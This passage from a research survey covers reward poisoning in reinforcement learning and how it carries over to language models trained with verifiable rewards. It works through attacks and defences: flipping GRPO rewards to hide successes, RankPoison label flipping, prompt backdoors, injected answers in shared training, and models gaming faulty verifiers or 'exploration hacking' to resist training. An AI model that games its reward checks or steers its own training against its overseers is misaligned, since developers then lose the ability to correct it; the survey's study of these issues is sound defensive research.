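Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Wu, Yang and colleagues that uses the enlarged bonus in tabular environments. The bonus is hard to carry over to deep reinforcement learning because, in a task like Hopper, the learner almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so N stays at 0 or 1 and C/N never shrinks. The learner would instead need to measure how much evidence it has about similar situations. That measure would also have to be reliable under attack, since it would determine which actions the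 learner keeps trying.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) states that algorithms like those of Lykouris and Chen usually have no practical implementation or experimental results. It is therefore unclear whether an enlarged bonus would stop action evasion in Hopper, or how much training that would take.

### Planning for a known kind of attack

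The methods so far assume only a limit on the corruption. A learner can do better if it also knows how the attacker chooses what to change. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem and colleagues, 2021), the attacker makes a target policy optimal by some margin while changing the rewards as little as possible. The defender considers every set of true rewards that this attack could have changed into the observed rewards, and picks the policy with the best worst-case value across them.

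A bandit with two actions shows how this can help. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker wants his target action's reward to exceed the other's by at least 0.1, while minimising the sum of the squared changes. If it already does, he changes nothing. Otherwise he raises the target's reward and lowers the other's by the same amount, until the gap is exactly 0.1.

A defender who observes a lead of 0.3 can therefore trust it. If he observes 0.55 for the target and 0.45 for the other action, the true rewards might match those values, or they might be 0.35 and 0.65, or even 0 and 1. Always choosing the target could then earn nothing. Choosing each action half the time earns 0.5 on average in every case, which is the best guarantee available.

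This defence fails if the attacker doesn't behave as expected. If the attacker aims for a lead of 0.11 and the defender assumes 0.1, the defender treats the observed lead as genuine. Action evasion uses penalties far larger than the minimum, so this defender would also trust the lead it produces.

In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the defender learn which defence setting to use. In each of T rounds, the attacker chooses an attack setting, such as the margin, and poisons the reward function. The defender sees the whole poisoned function, chooses one of D defence settings and computes a policy, then learns how well that policy scored on the true rewards. The attacker has an unlimited budget, knows the environment, sees the defender's choices and adapts to them.

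If the true rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, the defender uses Exp3, an algorithm that picks settings at random and favours those that have done well. Over T rounds with D settings, he loses at most order √(TD ln D) compared with always using the single setting that was best in hindsight. With ten settings and 10,000 rounds, that is about 480, ignoring constant factors, or 0.05 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. No defence can make the loss grow more slowly than √T in this case. If the true rewards come from a fixed distribution, another algorithm slows the growth to T^(1/3), T^(1/4) or log T, depending on how smoothly the attacker changes his strategy.

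Nika and colleagues also prove that defences that ignore the form of the attack or the poisoned rewards can do much worse, with losses proportional to T. In three synthetic environments, their methods beat a learner that ignored the attack, a defence with a fixed setting and a simpler learning defence.

The guarantee has weaknesses as an answer to reward poisoning. It compares the defender with the best available setting, which may itself perform badly if none of the settings suits the attack. It also assumes he receives an uncorrupted score for his policy after every round. An ordinary learner under attack has no such score, and an owner who had one could use it to notice that the learner was failing. Finally, the defender doesn't have to explore, since he sees the complete poisoned reward function before choosing a policy.

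### Training against attackers

Sasnauskas and colleagues train a learner to cope with attacks instead of deriving a defence. They start from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a neural network trained on many tasks to predict the best action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. In a new task, the network's parameters stay fixed but its choices change as the record grows, so it acts as a learning algorithm without further training. An attacker who falsifies the rewards in the record can mislead DPT, just as falsified rewards can mislead UCB1.

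Their version, AT-DPT, adds a stage of adversarial training. The researchers sample 200 tasks and train a separate attacker for each. After every round, the attackers learn to reduce the network's true reward, and the network learns to predict the best action from the poisoned records. A separate source, called an oracle, supplies that action.

In the main experiment, each task was a bandit with five arms and 500 steps. The arms' average payoffs lay between 0 and 1, and the attacker could alter each payoff with probability 0.4. The table gives the total loss in true reward, which would be about 167 for a learner that picked arms at random.

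| Learner | Attacker trained against this learner | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| UCB with trimmed means | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Under a trained attack, AT-DPT lost far less than the other learners, including a version of UCB designed for corrupted rewards. Without an attack, it did only slightly worse than it would have without the extra training. However, it had the highest loss of the five under the random attack, which shifted each arm's payoffs by random amounts. The training seems to have taught it more about how trained attackers behave than about how to handle false rewards in general.

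A test with adaptive attackers supports the same conclusion. These attackers were themselves transformers that could respond to the learner's earlier choices. A network trained only on simpler attackers lost 88.1 against them, about as much as Thompson sampling. A network trained against adaptive attackers lost 37.1, but its loss without an attack rose to 21.3. The owner therefore has to anticipate the kind of attacker as well as the size of the attack.

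In bandits where the arms share features, AT-DPT lost 2.5 under attack and 3.9 without one, while a robust version of UCB lost about 35 under attack. AT-DPT may have done better under attack by chance, or the attack may have helped it, because an attacker who always penalises the best arm reveals which arm is best to a learner that has seen many such attacks.

These experiments also restricted the attackers by randomly choosing which payoffs they could alter, so about 60% of each arm's payoffs stayed unaltered. Action evasion alters every payoff from the penalised actions while the budget lasts, so the network would have to rely on what it had learned about tasks and attackers during training.

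The advantage was smaller in tasks with several states. In a five-by-five grid with two goals, AT-DPT earned 242 per episode, DPT 144 and natural policy gradient 229, each against its own attackers. Natural policy gradient had first trained for 100 episodes in the same environment, whereas AT-DPT started without that training. Without an attack, AT-DPT earned 267 and DPT 307, so the protection reduced the reward by about 13%.

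AT-DPT also depends on the oracle. When the researchers replaced 30% of its answers in the bandit tasks with the second-best arm, the loss rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without one. Training such a network requires many similar tasks with known solutions, which usually aren't available for a robot learning a new skill.

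## Does the argument hold for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Most of the learners discussed so far started with no knowledge and learned only from rewards. A large language model first learns to write fluently from a huge body of text, and reinforcement learning then only adjusts what it does. Experiments show that false rewards can mislead such a model, sometimes disastrously. Nobody appears to have shown that an attacker can steer its exploration by altering a small share of the rewards, although one test of a faulty scoring program comes close.

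In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier scores the model's answers. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a reference answer, and in programming it runs the model's code against tests. A correct answer normally gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The prompt serves as the state, and the whole answer serves as the action.

The model explores by sampling. It picks each word partly at random, so it gives different answers to the same prompt. Engineers can make the answers more varied by raising a setting called the temperature or by adding an entropy bonus.

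### Eight answers to one prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage of

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model answers a hard problem eight times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer's advantage is about 2.65, and each wrong answer's is about −0.38, so the model moves strongly towards the correct answer.

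If an attacker changes the single 1 to a 0, all eight rewards equal the mean, so all eight advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rare success. This follows from the method's arithmetic and is not a demonstrated attack. A verifier that wrongly rejects the correct answer has the same effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes such errors as depriving the learner of informative gradients, the signals used to update it.

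The attacker altered one reward in eight here. If the model solved the problem only 1% of the time, he could hide every success by altering 1% of the rewards for that prompt. He would need so few alterations because successes are rare, not because the model explores efficiently. Zero advantages don't push the model away from the correct answer, so it keeps finding that answer 1% of the time and the attacker has to keep hiding it. If he stops, the model can learn from its next success.

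To drive the model away from the correct answer, the attacker would have to score it below the others. If he reported −1 for it, its advantage would be −2.65 and each wrong answer's would be 0.38. He can't do this if the verifier gives only 0s and 1s.

The attacker can do more if a problem has two correct methods. If he reports a reward of 0 for every answer that uses the first method, the model learns to favour the second, and he alters fewer rewards as the first becomes rarer. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised version of GRPO that covers this case. When one type of answer always earns 1 and another always earns 0, the share of answers earning 0 eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time. The expected number of alterations would therefore approach a fixed limit, however long training lasts. In this setting, the model behaves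 as the efficient-learner assumption requires, and the argument from bandits holds. However, the attack only changes which correct method the model uses.

### Poisoned preference labels

Earlier attacks targeted the human judgements behind the rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores.

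*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) flipped 5% of the preference labels to make a model give longer answers, which take more computation to produce. The attack, RankPoison, starts with pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer. It keeps the pairs whose two answers get similar scores from an unpoisoned reward model, then flips the labels on those that differ most in length. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words). Flipping 5% picked at random from the pairs with a shorter preferred answer gave an average of 74 tokens.

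As in the control tasks, the attacker did better by choosing which labels to corrupt. But here the attacker changes the labels before reinforcement learning begins, so the model's exploration doesn't explain why corrupting 5% was enough. Because the reward model generalises from the labels to every answer it scores, false labels on 5% of the pairs can distort far more than 5% of the rewards.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO with a rule-based verifier prevents this attack because it uses no preference labels. An attacker would instead have to tamper with the verifier, its reference answers or the scores it produces.

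### Random errors in the rewards

Language models can tolerate many random errors in their training rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short Python programs and flipped some of the test results. When they flipped all the results for randomly chosen groups of answers, the average score late in training stayed within 0.01 of the error-free score of 0.890 at error rates up to 20%. It was about 0.02 lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. Each setting had only three to six runs, so the true losses could be larger. Flipping the results for individual answers did more damage. At a 10% error rate, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.884 without errors.

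In the eight-answer example, flipping the whole group's rewards reverses every advantage. If this happens to a random 20% of groups, the uncorrupted groups outweigh the reversed ones, and the average advantage is still 60% of its true size. If each answer's reward instead has a separate 10% chance of being flipped, the seven wrong answers receive an average of 0.7 rewards per group, while the one correct answer receives 0.9. The model then reinforces mistakes almost as often as the correct answer.

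Rad and colleagues give a general condition for learning when the verifier makes random errors. The model learns if the verifier accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, learns nothing if the two shares are equal, and gets worse if the share of wrong answers accepted is larger. Their experiments on programming tasks agreed with this. An attacker who flips rewards at random would therefore have to flip about half of them to stop the model from learning at all.

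Verifiers also make many errors without an attacker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, reports that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Models also differ in how well they tolerate wrong rewards. The review describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% when 40% of questions had flipped rewards and 76% when none did, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards.

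Wrong reference answers are a more systematic problem because they reward the same mistake every time a question comes up. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used a model's own wrong answers as references. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. They also dispute earlier claims that training on wrong references is harmless, because at least 16% of the supposedly wrong references in an earlier dataset were correct.

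In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the model easily earned rewards by repeating its own mistakes, and its answers became less varied. So false rewards can reduce a language model's exploration. But the loss with 10% false rewards was small, whereas false rewards on 1% of steps made TD3 fail in Hopper.

### Errors that favour particular answers

False rewards do much more harm when they consistently favour one kind of bad answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty verifiers. One verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and the model learned to write Python-like code and then make up the result. Gupta and Joshi give the resulting accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, since a model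 can start with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly.

Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model produced the favoured pattern at the start, and on whether answers with that pattern were better or worse than average. A common pattern that went with bad answers led to collapse, while a rare one became rarer still and had little effect. An attacker who wants to promote bad behaviour therefore has to pick a pattern the model already produces fairly often.

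These false rewards are bonuses, so the model learns to collect more of them. A verifier that accepted answers that were merely close was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar pattern in runs of only 320 answers. The verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. However, that model already exploited the verifier in 56% of its answers before the test began.

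A faulty verifier can therefore accept few wrong answers at first and still ruin the model. But an attacker who imitated it would eventually have to falsify almost every reward. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, using a correct verifier on every second step prevented a collapse, but using one on every tenth step did not.

In their closest test to action evasion, the verifier instead gave false zeros, rejecting correct answers written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model got past the language detector by adding repetitive English words. The verifier rejected close to 100% of correct answers at first, but this share fell quickly, and training improved the models' arithmetic after a delay.

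This result fits the argument well. The models moved away from whatever received a false zero, so false zeros became less common. The result resembles action evasion in the maze without walls, where the learner goes around a forbidden move and still reaches the exit. Here, the false zeros changed how the models wrote their answers but did not stop them from learning arithmetic.

However, Egashira and colleagues studied faulty verifiers rather than an attacker, and they did not cap the number of false rewards. Their models began with an accuracy of about 20%, so roughly a fifth of all rewards were false at the start. Gupta and Joshi's review, which covers work up to September 2026, describes no attack that steers a language model's exploration by altering a small, capped share of its rewards.

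### Tampering with prompts and answers

Poisoning a small share of the training data has worked in another attack on RLVR. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning less than 2% of the training prompts, without altering the verifier or its rewards.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) attacked a form of training in which several computers share the answers their models sample. A malicious participant supplied a quarter of the answers. In one test, these were correct solutions with an unwanted phrase added, so they earned rewards. After about 40 rounds of training, the other models included the phrase in almost every answer. The attacker directly controlled part of the group's exploration and did not need to falsify any rewards.

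Exploration hacking is a separate problem in which the model itself strategically changes what it tries during training to influence the outcome. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid high-reward answers and found that these models could resist later reinforcement learning, even though no outside attacker had corrupted the rewards.

### How the conditions differ from the control tasks

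A robot in Hopper starts with almost random movements, but a language model starts out much more likely to give some answers than others. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the model never samples an answer that initially has zero probability, so it can never learn that answer, even if an attacker corrupts the rewards.

Those habits can even matter more than the rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. Other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that Qwen had seen the test problems during its earlier training.

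Many training methods also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are not normalised within groups. A model that maximises its average reward minus this penalty can then change the starting odds between two answers by a factor of at most e^(1/β), whether the rewards are true or false. This limit is about 2.7 if β = 1 but about 22,000 if β = 0.1, so a weak penalty offers little protection. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that earlier work found reward hacking when the penalty was weak. Blagoev and colleagues point out that several papers propose removing the penalty from GRPO.

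The length of training matters too. Egashira and colleagues' models gave 128,000 answers in a full run, more than the 80,000 steps in CartPole. But each model was given each prompt only once and answered it four times, so an attacker couldn't wait for it to stop giving a particular answer to that prompt. The attacker would have to penalise something that recurs across prompts, such as a format or method, and a short run would leave less time for it to become rare.

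Verifiable rewards are also usually limited to 0 and 1, which restricts an attacker in the same way as tight reward clipping. Without that limit, GRPO would still cap the influence of a single false reward, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed about 2.65 in either direction. But one extreme reward could nearly erase the difference between the other right and wrong answers in the group. If four of the eight answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If an attacker then reports −1,000 for one correct answer, its advantage becomes about −2.65, and the other seven all get about 0.38, whether they are right or wrong. An owner could prevent this by rejecting any score other than 0 or 1.
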